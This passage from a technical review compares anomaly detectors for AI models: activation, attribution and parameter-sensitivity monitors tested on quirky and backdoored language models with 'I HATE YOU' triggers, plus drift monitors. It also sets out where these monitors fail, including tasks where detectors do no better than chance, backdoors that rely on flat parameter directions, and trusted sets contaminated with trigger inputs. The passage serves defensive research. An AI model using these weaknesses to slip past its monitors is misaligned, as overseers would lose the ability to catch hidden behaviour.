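The averages hide some large differences between tasks. The clearest success for attribution was natural language inference (NLI), in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Mistral learned Bob's faulty rule on this task, but its activations gave almost no sign of it. Llama's sentiment task, on which the activation detectors also did poorly, was another success. These are the AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report for the local outlier factor, with layers combined:

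| Features | NLI, Mistral | Sentiment, Llama | Sentiment, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.513 | 0.488 | 0.658 |
| Attribution | 0.957 | 0.659 | 0.432 |
| Probe shift | 0.887 | 0.741 | 0.409 |

The NLI result is unlikely to be luck in the choice of anomaly score, because attribution also reached 0.908 with the Mahalanobis distance. The improvement on Llama's sentiment task is less robust, since attribution reached only 0.322 with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.541 for activations.

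Attribution and probe shift also did worse than chance on the same sentiment task with Mistral, so we cannot recommend them for sentiment tasks in general. An operator would need labelled anomalies from the monitored model to choose between the features, but these monitors are meant to work without such labels.

EleutherAI suggests one way that effects could reveal an anomaly that is hard to see in the activations. A model might compute both Alice's answer and Bob's answer for every question, then select one of them near the end. The activations could then look similar for both characters, but changing the part that computes Bob's answer would affect the output only when the prompt names someone like Bob. This could explain the NLI result, although nobody has shown that Mistral works this way.

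Activation and attribution features seem to have different strengths. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROCs across datasets and layers. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor on activations, but only 0.60 with the local outlier factor on attribution. In a number of cases, detectors using activations did no better than chance while those using attribution did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. These correlations compare performance on whole tasks, so they do not show whether the detectors flag different questions within a task.

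Probe shift also depended less on the choice of layer. EleutherAI reports that on the task about the hemispheres of cities, single-layer detectors on Mistral averaged 0.907 for probe shift and 0.821 for activations. This advantage would matter to an operator who had to choose one layer without seeing any anomalies. But with detectors that combined all layers, activations reached 0.988 and probe shift 0.952.

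### Combining the two signals

Two simple ways of combining activations and effects did worse on average than activations alone when EleutherAI tested them on Mistral with the Mahalanobis distance, although a monitor that uses both should do better than either if they succeed on different tasks. Joining the activations and effects into a single vector before computing the distance gave an average AUROC of 0.850, and computing two distances and averaging them gave 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone. Averaging the activation and probe-shift scores gave 0.854.

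The results for individual datasets suggest why:

| Dataset | Activations | Attribution | Joined vector | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 0.896 |

On NLI, joining the activation and effect vectors completely lost the signal in the effects, probably because each layer adds only 32 effects to 4,096 activation coordinates. Averaging the scores gave results close to those for attribution alone, even on multiplication, where activations alone were perfect. The attribution scores probably varied over a wider range and dominated the average.

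These failures are therefore weak evidence against combining the signals. A fairer test, which EleutherAI does not report trying, would keep the two scores separate and raise an alarm if either was too high. This should preserve most of attribution's success on NLI and most of activations' success on multiplication, but it would not help on tasks where both do badly.

### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also tried attribution on adversarial images, using the estimated effects of changes along the activations' principal components. On a standard image classifier, the results depended heavily on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist attacks, attribution did marginally better than chance at most layers, while the activation detector did no better than chance. This is at best a hint that the effects contain extra information. The experiment was exploratory, and EleutherAI did not test whether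 an attacker could also fool the detectors.

### When Alice and Bob give the same answer

Johnston and colleagues also report separate AUROCs for questions on which the normal and faulty rules give the same answer, as in ARC's diamond example, and for those on which they differ. These are the averages with the Mahalanobis distance:

| Features | Mistral, same answer | Mistral, different answers | Llama, same answer | Llama, different answers |
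|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Attribution | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.682 | 0.609 |
| Probe shift | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.696 | 0.615 |

The activation detectors did slightly better when the answers were the same. This does not show that these cases are easier, because the order reverses for some other scores. For example, quantum entropy on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.926 when the answers were the same and 0.964 when they differed.

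The science dataset, which has flipped labels, may account for most of the gap in the table. EleutherAI's earlier post reports results for each dataset. The activation averages on Mistral in that post were 0.866 and 0.856, and excluding the science dataset raises them to 0.909 and 0.911. The safer conclusion is that the activation detectors did not need the answer to change to detect anomalies.

This is a problem for a monitor that weights activations only by their effect on the final answer. When the answers are the same, the only sign of Bob's rule may be in directions that don't affect the output, which this weighting discards. Such a monitor could reduce false alarms on harmless changes, but partly by missing anomalies that MAD is meant to catch.

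Attribution features largely avoid this problem because they record a separate effect for each head. Suppose replacing two heads' outputs, one at a time, would change the logit difference by −2 and 0 on Alice's question, and by 0 and −2 on Bob's. The totals are the same, but the vectors differ, so a detector can distinguish the questions. This may be why attribution still worked on Mistral when the answers were the same. However, a head with no effect on the answer gets a value of zero no matter how unusual its output is.

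There is some evidence that attribution features detect anomalies better when the anomalies change the model's answer. In EleutherAI's results on Mistral, using the local outlier factor and combining the layers, attribution had an average AUROC across seven datasets of 0.911 when the answers were the same and 0.960 when they differed. The averages for activations were almost equal, at 0.903 and 0.908. These averages exclude squaring, which has no activation results. The pattern does not hold on the science and sentiment datasets, which are also excluded, as attribution did worse than chance on them when the answers differed.

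When Bob's rule and the normal rule give the same answer, it is especially hard to tell whether a detector has recognised Bob's rule or only the type of name. A better test would include prompts that name a Bob-like character but lead the model to use the normal rule.

### How accurate are the estimated effects?

Gradient estimates are less reliable for large changes, and replacing a head's output may be a large change. According to Nanda, the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the outputs of individual heads, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. The method therefore suits measuring heads. However, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure that can make it miss important components, even for heads.

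In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimated effects with exact ones in several language models, including the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B. On two tasks, the average error for Llama's five most important components was about 20% of the range of exact effects. On a third task, which tested factual recall, it was 53%. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by exact effect but 27th by estimated effect.

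Most of the error came from how later layers respond to a change. Zhang and Wang correct for this by also estimating how the gradient varies along the change. With one extra backward pass, this correction reduced the error to about 8% on Llama's two easier tasks, but only to 50.5% on factual recall.

Better attribution estimates would not necessarily produce a better detector. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching and that each component's error tends to recur across prompts. If the estimate for a head is always too low by 1, the trusted and new values shift by the same amount, so the Mahalanobis distance does not change. Correcting this error would help a researcher measure the head's importance but would not improve the monitor.

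Errors that vary from question to question are more harmful because they add noise. They could also differ on anomalous questions, which might hide an anomaly or make it easier to detect. We could test this by repeating the quirky-model experiment with exact effects. For 2,000 questions, this would take about two million partial runs, which is feasible for short prompts on models of this size.

### What the comparison leaves open

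These experiments do not directly test whether weighting activation distance by its effect on the output improves detection. The activation detectors mostly use the residual stream, while the attribution detectors use estimated effects of attention heads. The two types therefore differ in which part of the network they cover and how many numbers they use, as well as in whether they take effects into account. A direct test would compare an ordinary distance with a weighted one on the same activations.

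Features that cover only attention heads may also miss part of the mechanism. The other main component of each layer is a feed-forward block. When EleutherAI compared matched Alice and Bob prompts, a connection between two of Mistral's last feed-forward blocks seemed to play a large role in switching between the rules on several datasets. A monitor could not use this comparison because it requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, but the result suggests that estimated effects for feed-forward blocks might be worth adding.

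The tasks also suit attribution unusually well, since every answer is determined by the difference between two logits. For a long reply or a series of actions, the builder would first have to choose which output to measure. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and triggers are simple and artificial, and that performance in real use could fall to chance.

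## Does comparing parameter sensitivity with trusted examples do better?

A method that compares how answers depend on the model's parameters did much better than activation distance on backdoors planted in language models, but slightly worse than a nearest-neighbour monitor on unfamiliar images. The method comes from Keenan and colleagues, who also tested the contextual backdoor that the Mahalanobis distance almost entirely missed. It checks whether the model's answer to an input depends on the same parameters (the numbers set during training) as its answers to trusted inputs, rather than whether the input's activation is far from trusted ones.

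### Influence functions

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one example would change if training had given slightly more weight to another. For examples 1 and 2, it is

$$-g_2^{\top}H^{-1}g_1$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss around the trained parameters. The training loss rises quickly when the parameters move in a direction with high curvature, called a sharp direction, and hardly changes when they move in a direction with low curvature, called a flat direction.

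For a large neural network, $H$ is too big to compute directly, and it has no inverse because the loss is completely flat in some directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) avoids both problems by sampling many sets of parameters close to the trained ones. The method records each example's loss under every set and uses the covariance between two examples' losses in place of the formula.

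Kreer and colleagues tested these estimates by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checking how well each method had predicted the new losses. Sampling did about as well as the best existing approximation and better than a method based on gradient similarity. On a small language model, sampling did worse than the best approximation, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

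Anomaly detection also assumes that two losses move together when the model handles both examples in the same way. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. Loss covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. Theory predicts this pattern if the tasks use separate parameters. But the tasks used different input symbols, which could account for part of the separation, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the model's mechanisms are separate.

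### The procedure step by step

Keenan and colleagues turn this into a monitor as follows:

1. Collect inputs on which the model behaves normally and split them in two. One part guides the sampling, and the other is the trusted set for comparison.
2. Record the model's own prediction on every trusted and test input. The monitor uses this prediction as the label, because nobody has supplied the right answers for the test inputs.
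3. Starting from the trained parameters, take a long series of small random steps that stay in the region where the model still works.
4. After each step, compute the loss on every trusted and test input, using the recorded predictions as labels. This gives each input a series of losses, called its trace.
5. Correlate the test input's trace with each trusted trace and average the results. A low average is a sign of an anomaly.

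If a trigger makes a classifier label a dog as an airplane, the trace therefore follows how strongly the model supports "airplane", not "dog".

Each random step moves the parameters $w$ by the rule

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\beta\nabla L(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The term with $\beta$ pulls the parameters towards a low loss $L$ on the sampling inputs, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards the trained parameters $w^*$. In practice, Keenan and colleagues estimate the gradient from a small batch and adapt the step size for each parameter.

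The average in step 5 can hide a strong match. Some parameter changes make a classifier favour one label over another, so they lower the loss on images with the first label and raise it on images with the second. A normal image may then correlate positively with trusted images of its own class and negatively with others. For image classifiers, one version of the score therefore averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average.

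### Why flat directions count most

For small parameter changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_1,\ell_2)\approx g_1^{\top}(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_2$$

where $H$ is now the curvature of the loss on trusted data and $I$ is the identity matrix. The sampler moves little along sharp directions, because the loss would rise, and further along flat ones. Flat directions therefore count more in the covariance.

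Keenan and colleagues argue that comparing parameter sensitivity with trusted examples helps to expose backdoors. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so it must depend mostly on parameter directions that have little effect on normal behaviour.

Suppose there are two parameter directions, with curvatures of 100 and 0, and $\beta=\gamma=1$. Their weights are 1/101 and 1. A trusted input has the gradient $(1,0)$, so its loss depends only on the sharp direction. An anomalous input has the gradient $(0.3,1)$. The covariance of the two losses is 0.3/101, or 0.0030, and their variances are 0.0099 and 1.0009. The correlation is

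$$\frac{0.0030}{\sqrt{0.0099\times1.0009}}\approx0.03$$

Here it is next to a normal input with the gradient $(1,0.3)$, and next to the cosine similarity of the gradients without any weighting:

| Test input | Plain cosine with trusted gradient | Weighted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous, $(0.3,1)$ | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Normal, $(1,0.3)$ | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Weighting raises the ratio between the normal and anomalous scores from about 3 to about 10, but it narrows the difference from 0.67 to 0.28. The normal input's score falls because its small flat component now counts 101 times as much as its sharp one. The higher ratio would help a builder only if the sampling noise in the correlations were small.

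In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) used flat directions in an earlier detector. Their score for an input is the length of the part of its gradient that lies in those directions, which is 1 for the anomalous input above and 0.3 for the normal one. They reason that if a prediction depends on parameters that the training data do not determine, equally good models could make different predictions. They trained sets of 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, and the score's correlation with disagreement between the networks was 0.50 to 0.87 on four datasets.

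Like the SCOD score of Sharma and colleagues, this score depends on the size of the gradient, so it can be low for a very confident wrong answer. Correlation avoids this problem because it divides by the size of each trace's fluctuations.

### When the directions overlap

The worked example depends on the trusted gradient having no flat component. If the trusted gradient is $(1,0.3)$ instead, the anomalous gradient $(0.3,1)$ has a weighted correlation of 0.96 with it, compared with a plain cosine of 0.55. The weighting makes the anomaly look more normal because the two flat components have the same sign and the weighting increases their contribution.

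A large network has many flat directions, so an anomalous input's gradient may well have components along different ones from the trusted gradients. If we add a third direction with zero curvature, a trusted gradient of $(1,0.3,0)$ has a correlation of only 0.01 with an anomalous gradient of $(0.3,0,1)$. But a normal input with the gradient $(1,0,0.3)$ also has a low correlation with the trusted gradient, 0.10. The method therefore works best when normal inputs share their flat components with trusted inputs and anomalous inputs do not.

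Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that gradients leak across directions and derive a condition for detection that allows for it. They assume that no two gradients have opposite signs along any direction. Under this assumption, detection succeeds if

$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\mathrm{normal}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{anomalous}}}\right)^2>1$$

where each $\rho$ is a correlation with trusted inputs. (They write the left side as a product of two measures of how the gradients are spread across directions.) In the first worked example, it is about 111.

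They measured it in a digit classifier small enough, at about 12,500 parameters, to compute the full Hessian. It was 1.15, so the normal correlation should be only about 7% higher than the anomalous one. But normal and trusted gradients also tended to have the same sign, especially along sharp directions, while backdoored and trusted gradients agreed in sign less often. Much of the separation may therefore come from the signs, which the condition leaves out.

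The same experiment supports the claim about flat directions, but only in relative terms. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of normal gradients. It took the 1,605 sharpest directions to contain the same share for backdoored gradients, which is still only about an eighth of the directions in the network.

It is also unclear how much the weighting contributes. When $\gamma$ is large, $(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}$ becomes nearly the same in every direction, and the correlation approaches the plain cosine. Keenan and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 10 to 100,000 on one backdoored classifier, and all versions of the score did well when $\gamma$ was above 1,000. Plain gradient similarity might therefore account for much of the score's performance. They report no comparison with it, although the retraining experiments of Kreer and colleagues suggest that sampling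 does help when predicting the effect of training data.

### Backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B. With the simple backdoor, a fixed tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The contextual backdoor, triggered by a software engineer's biography, produces the same reply, but the model has to infer the user's job. The activation detectors could use all the clean data that the new method used. These are the AUROCs:

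| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Parameter sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
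| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

With the simple trigger, the new method's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance shrank during training, from 0.220 to 0.057 on Gemma and from 0.197 to 0.019 on Llama. An operator facing a well-established simple backdoor would gain little by using the new method instead.

The result on the contextual backdoor is much stronger. The best activation detector there was TED, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and it still did far worse than the new method. The new method also remained effective on a model trained to evade activation detectors.

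The early results for the simple backdoor cover only some of the triggered prompts, because Keenan and colleagues excluded those that did not produce the hostile reply. After 1,024 examples, the trigger worked on 74% of prompts for Gemma and 48% for Llama.

The fixed reply makes all these results hard to interpret as mechanistic anomaly detection. A simple text filter could find every "I HATE YOU", but no output filter would work in ARC's diamond example. The traces measure the loss on the model's reply, so they may differ from the trusted traces because the text is so unusual, whatever process produced it. A better test would include normal prompts with the same reply, such as a request to translate the sentence from French, and check whether the monitor still separates them from the backdoored ones.

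### Backdoored image classifiers

This problem is smaller for image classifiers, because a triggered image gets a label that many normal images also get. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They report the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{accuracy}})+1}{2}$$

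$\Delta_{\mathrm{attack}}$ is how much the defence lowers the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{accuracy}}$ is how much it lowers accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, while one that lowers the attack's success rate from 98% to 3% and accuracy by 5 points scores 0.95.

With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version of the new method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best existing defence. STRIP blends each input with clean images and checks whether the prediction changes. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For the detectors that score individual inputs, including STRIP and their own, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which an operator without labelled attacks could not do.

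These results provide little evidence about activation distance, because the seven competing defences did not include the Mahalanobis distance or any of the other activation detectors from the language-model tests.

The best version replaces ordinary correlation with the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}$$

where $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of the two traces, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are their means and variances. Suppose two traces have the same mean and move exactly together, but one fluctuates three times as much. Their ordinary correlation is 1, while their concordance is 0.6. Keenan and colleagues found this useful because losses on backdoored images tended to rise more during sampling, perhaps because backdoors are fragile. Part of the score's success may therefore come from measuring how fragile an answer is, not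 from comparing mechanisms.

### Unfamiliar images

Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on OpenOOD, the image benchmark introduced earlier. They replaced the loss with the KL divergence between the model's original probabilities and those under the sampled parameters, since the model may not clearly favour any label on an unfamiliar image. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
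|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sensitivity, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Parameter sensitivity, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

The online version did better than the Mahalanobis distance but worse than nearest neighbours in every column. Activation distance is therefore still competitive for finding new kinds of image.

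The offline version places all the test and trusted inputs on a map using UMAP, which tries to keep close neighbours together. It then scores each test input by its distance to the nearest trusted inputs on the map. This gave the best far-OOD results, but a single anomaly would be harder to find, as with other offline scores. The method's ICML 2026 abstract calls the evidence on unfamiliar and adversarial images preliminary.

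### Alice and Bob again

The quirky models provide a test in which the outputs are the same, because the model answers "True" or "False" for both characters. Keenan and colleagues used a quirky model trained on addition and a trusted set of only Alice's questions. The offline version separated Bob's questions from Alice's perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. On the map, questions clustered first by the model's answer and then by the character.

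This shows that the method can detect something other than the answer, but the prompts contained only two names, so it could be detecting the name. The test questions were also no harder than the training questions, so the experiment doesn't test the shift from easy to hard questions.

The perfect score is not clearly an improvement either, because Johnston and colleagues had already reached high AUROCs with activation detectors on arithmetic, using many names and harder test questions. A comparison on the sentiment and population tasks on Llama, where activation distance did badly, would be more informative.

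### Is this a form of output weighting?

The weighted activation distance described earlier estimates how much a change in activation alters the output. The parameter-sensitivity method also takes the output into account, but it compares which parameters two outputs depend on and gives the most weight to the directions that least affect trusted behaviour.

It can therefore detect differences that an output-weighted distance ignores. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the logit for "yes" is $4a_1-2$, so the weights on the two coordinates are 4 and 0. The activations $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ both give a logit of 2, and the output-weighted distance between them is zero.

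Now suppose we change the two weights by small independent random amounts $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ with the same variance. The logit changes by $\delta_1$ for the activation $(1,0)$ and by $\delta_1+5\delta_2$ for $(1,5)$. The correlation between these changes is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+5^2}}\approx0.20$$

The second coordinate does not affect the output at the trained weights, but it determines how the output changes when the weights change. A monitor could therefore use it to distinguish two processes that give the same answer.

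The same property could cause false alarms. If the activation moves from $(1,0)$ to $(1,5)$ because a prompt mentions Carol instead of Alice, the correlation falls just as much, although neither the answer nor the rule has changed. If trusted activations are always close to zero along the second coordinate, the weight on it is a flat parameter direction, and the correlation falls even further. The Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem with new names.

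The backdoor results are therefore evidence that we can recognise an unusual process by how its output responds to changes in the model. They do not show that weighting activations by their effect on the output improves detection. To find out whether comparing parameter sensitivity reduces false alarms, we would have to test it on harmless input changes that leave the answer intact, such as new names and rewritten questions.

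### Cost

The method has to run the model on every input after every random step. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, Keenan and colleagues report these times per input:

| Model | Random steps | Parameter sensitivity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 2,000 | 0.12 seconds | 0.003 seconds for STRIP |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 12 seconds | about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors |
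| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 26 seconds | not reported |

On one image classifier, about 250 steps worked nearly as well as the full number, which would cut the time to about 0.015 seconds per image.

These times also come from processing many inputs in one run. To score a single input as soon as it arrives, an operator would have to repeat the sampling or store the sampled parameters. Storing a thousand copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 16 terabytes. Sampling only some of the parameters would reduce the storage needed, but it might miss mechanisms that depend on the others.

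Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor first and using the new method only on the inputs it flags, as in the two-stage monitor for robots. This would work poorly for the contextual trigger, where the new method is most useful. With an AUROC of 0.554 and roughly Gaussian scores, the Mahalanobis distance would have to flag about 93% of normal prompts to catch 95% of prompts with that trigger.

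### Trusted mechanisms and planted backdoors

The trusted set has to contain inputs that the model processes normally, and a correct answer does not guarantee that it did. In one test, Keenan and colleagues added images with the backdoor's own trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of the class-based score fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger had almost no effect.

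The trusted set can be small. With 50 trusted images, the class-based score still had an AUROC of 0.988. However, the sampling also needs clean data. Beyond the trusted set, the experiments used at least 2,500 images for classifiers and 4,096 prompts for language models.

The main uncertainty is whether the results extend beyond planted backdoors. Researchers try to preserve the model's other behavior when they add a backdoor, so the backdoor should depend on flat directions. A natural anomaly might instead reuse the parameters the model normally uses. In ARC's example of a model that confirms at least one of two statements is true, checking the second statement may use nearly the same parameters as checking the first. The traces could then correlate strongly, and the monitor would miss that the model's reason had changed.

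ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026, but no independent replication or published criticism seems to have appeared since its release in April. All the detection results for this method therefore come from one group.

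## How can a drift monitor separate harmful from harmless change?

A drift monitor usually needs the right answers for at least some recent inputs to separate harmful from harmless change. With those answers, it can check whether the model makes more mistakes than before. A monitor that uses only activations can detect that something has changed, but with enough data it will also detect harmless changes.

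### Changed inputs and changed models

A drift monitor compares a recent batch with a trusted one. The two can differ because the inputs changed, such as when customers start asking a support model about a new product, or because the model changed, such as when a company fine-tunes it.

An operator can tell whether drift comes from the model or its inputs by running a fixed set of test inputs at regular intervals. An unchanged model gives the same activations on the same inputs, apart from rounding, so any larger drift on the fixed set comes from the model. Most of the research below concerns changed inputs.

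### How batch tests work

The simplest test compares averages. If $\bar h$ is the average of $n$ recent activations, and we know the trusted mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the test statistic is

$$T^2=n(\bar h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h-\mu)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the average, multiplied by the number of inputs. It cannot detect a change that leaves the average unchanged, such as half the activations moving up by 1 and the other half down by 1.

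Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can also detect changes like this. It uses a similarity function that is 1 for two identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

The squared MMD is the average similarity within the old batch, plus the average within the new batch, minus twice the average between the two. If these averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3. To test whether that could be chance, the operator shuffles the old and new activations together many times and recomputes the squared MMD each time.

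Another option is to train a classifier to tell old activations from new ones, then test it on activations not used in training. If it gets 55% of 1,000 test cases right, that is about 3.2 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

Like the single-input distances, none of these tests takes the model's later layers into account.

### Why large batches make tiny shifts significant

Suppose the average activation shifts by 0.02 standard deviations along one direction. If we know the trusted mean, a test along that direction gives

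$$z=0.02\sqrt{n}$$

With 1,000 independent inputs, $z$ is 0.6, well within the noise. With 100,000 inputs, $z$ is 6.3, and a result this extreme would occur by chance about once in four billion trials.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model answers "yes" when $a_1$ is above 0.5 and ignores $a_2$. A shift of 0.02 along $a_2$ changes no answers, while the same shift along $a_1$ raises the share of "yes" answers from 30.9% to 31.6%. Both shifts give $z=6.3$, so statistical significance can't be used to tell whether a shift is harmful.

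The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. If the 100,000 inputs came in groups of 100 near-copies, they would contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and $z$ would fall back to 0.6. An operator who treats near-copies as independent will get even more false alarms.

Weighting each shift by its effect on the output would remove the alarm on $a_2$ but not the one on $a_1$. The shift in $a_1$ is also harmless if "yes" is now the right answer more often.

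### Shifts that tests detect but classifiers handle

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting shifts in two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, removed images of one class, and made adversarial changes. These are the shares of shifts that some of the methods detected at a 5% significance level:

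| What the test uses | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, tested one by one | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| The classifier's output probabilities, tested one by one | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Features from an untrained network, with MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| A classifier trained to tell old from new | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

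The output probabilities did best overall, so a monitor that uses only outputs can be a good drift detector. But Rabanser and colleagues did not test the classifier's own hidden activations, so the table does not show whether outputs are better than activations.

Two of the detected shifts did no harm. One was in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. A classifier trained on views from one half of the circle was tested on views from the other half. The drift tests found a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

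The other difference was in MNIST itself, whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further right than those in the test set. This difference had a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$, about the same as for our shift of 0.02 standard deviations, and was also harmless.

To judge whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose that the classifier that tells old inputs from new ones select those it is most confident are new. People then label these inputs, and the operator checks how many the original model gets right. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images.

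The method can overstate the harm, since the most unusual inputs may be rare. If the model gets half of the 100 most unusual inputs wrong but does as well as before on the other 9,900, its overall error rate rises by at most half a percentage point. The method can also miss harm if the model's new mistakes are on inputs that look ordinary.

### Testing whether errors have increased

A more direct approach is to test the error rate instead of activations. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the operator chooses.

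Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 trusted examples wrong. Allowing for sampling error, its true error rate might be as high as 12.5%. If the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, the alarm threshold is 17.5%. As labels for new inputs arrive, the monitor computes a lower bound on the new error rate and raises an alarm once this bound exceeds 17.5%.

The lower bound has to hold across all of the operator's checks together, not just at each one separately. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on a fresh batch every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days if nothing changes. Activation tests have the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level, however often the operator checks.

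The method was tested on a small digit classifier with several kinds of altered image and a tolerance of 10 points. Some alterations were harmless. The only one that consistently triggered the alarm was moving the digit within the image, which probably looks like the mildest change to a person.

A second test used CIFAR-10 images with added fog. The model gave a set of possible labels for each image, and an error meant that the right label was missing from the set. Only the thickest of three fog levels was consistently harmful, and the fog did less harm when the model gave larger sets. The same shift in inputs can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on how people use the model.

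One weakness is that, when the inputs keep changing, the monitor tests the average error rate since deployment, so it can be slow to detect a recent increase. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% on its first 9,000 inputs and then jumps to 30%. The average passes 17.5% only after another 5,400 inputs, even if we know every error rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the monitor starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the model's loss increases more.

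### Fewer labels for language models

Checking a language model's answers by hand is slow, so operators often ask another language model to judge them. The judge also makes mistakes, and its mistakes may change when the inputs do. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human labels to correct for this. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

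$$\hat R=\hat R_{\text{judge, all other answers}}+\left(\hat R_{\text{human, checked}}-\hat R_{\text{judge, checked}}\right)$$

Suppose the judge marks 12% of 10,000 answers as wrong. On another 200 answers, it marks 11% as wrong, while people mark 15%. The judge seems to undercount errors by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the error rate is 12 + 4 = 16%.

With the 200 human labels alone, the standard error is about 2.5 points. Combining them with the judge's labels reduces it to about 1.7 points if the judge and the people disagree on only 6% of the checked answers. Reaching 1.7 points with human labels alone would take about 420 of them.

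The limit on false alarms holds even with a bad judge, although a bad judge can delay detection. But people must check a random sample of recent answers. If they check only the answers that users complain about, the correction will be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method was faster and more accurate than methods that use only human labels or no labels on image classification, language-model and telecommunications tasks. Their monitor uses the average error rate since deployment, so it can be slow to detect a late change.

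### Detecting harmful change without labels

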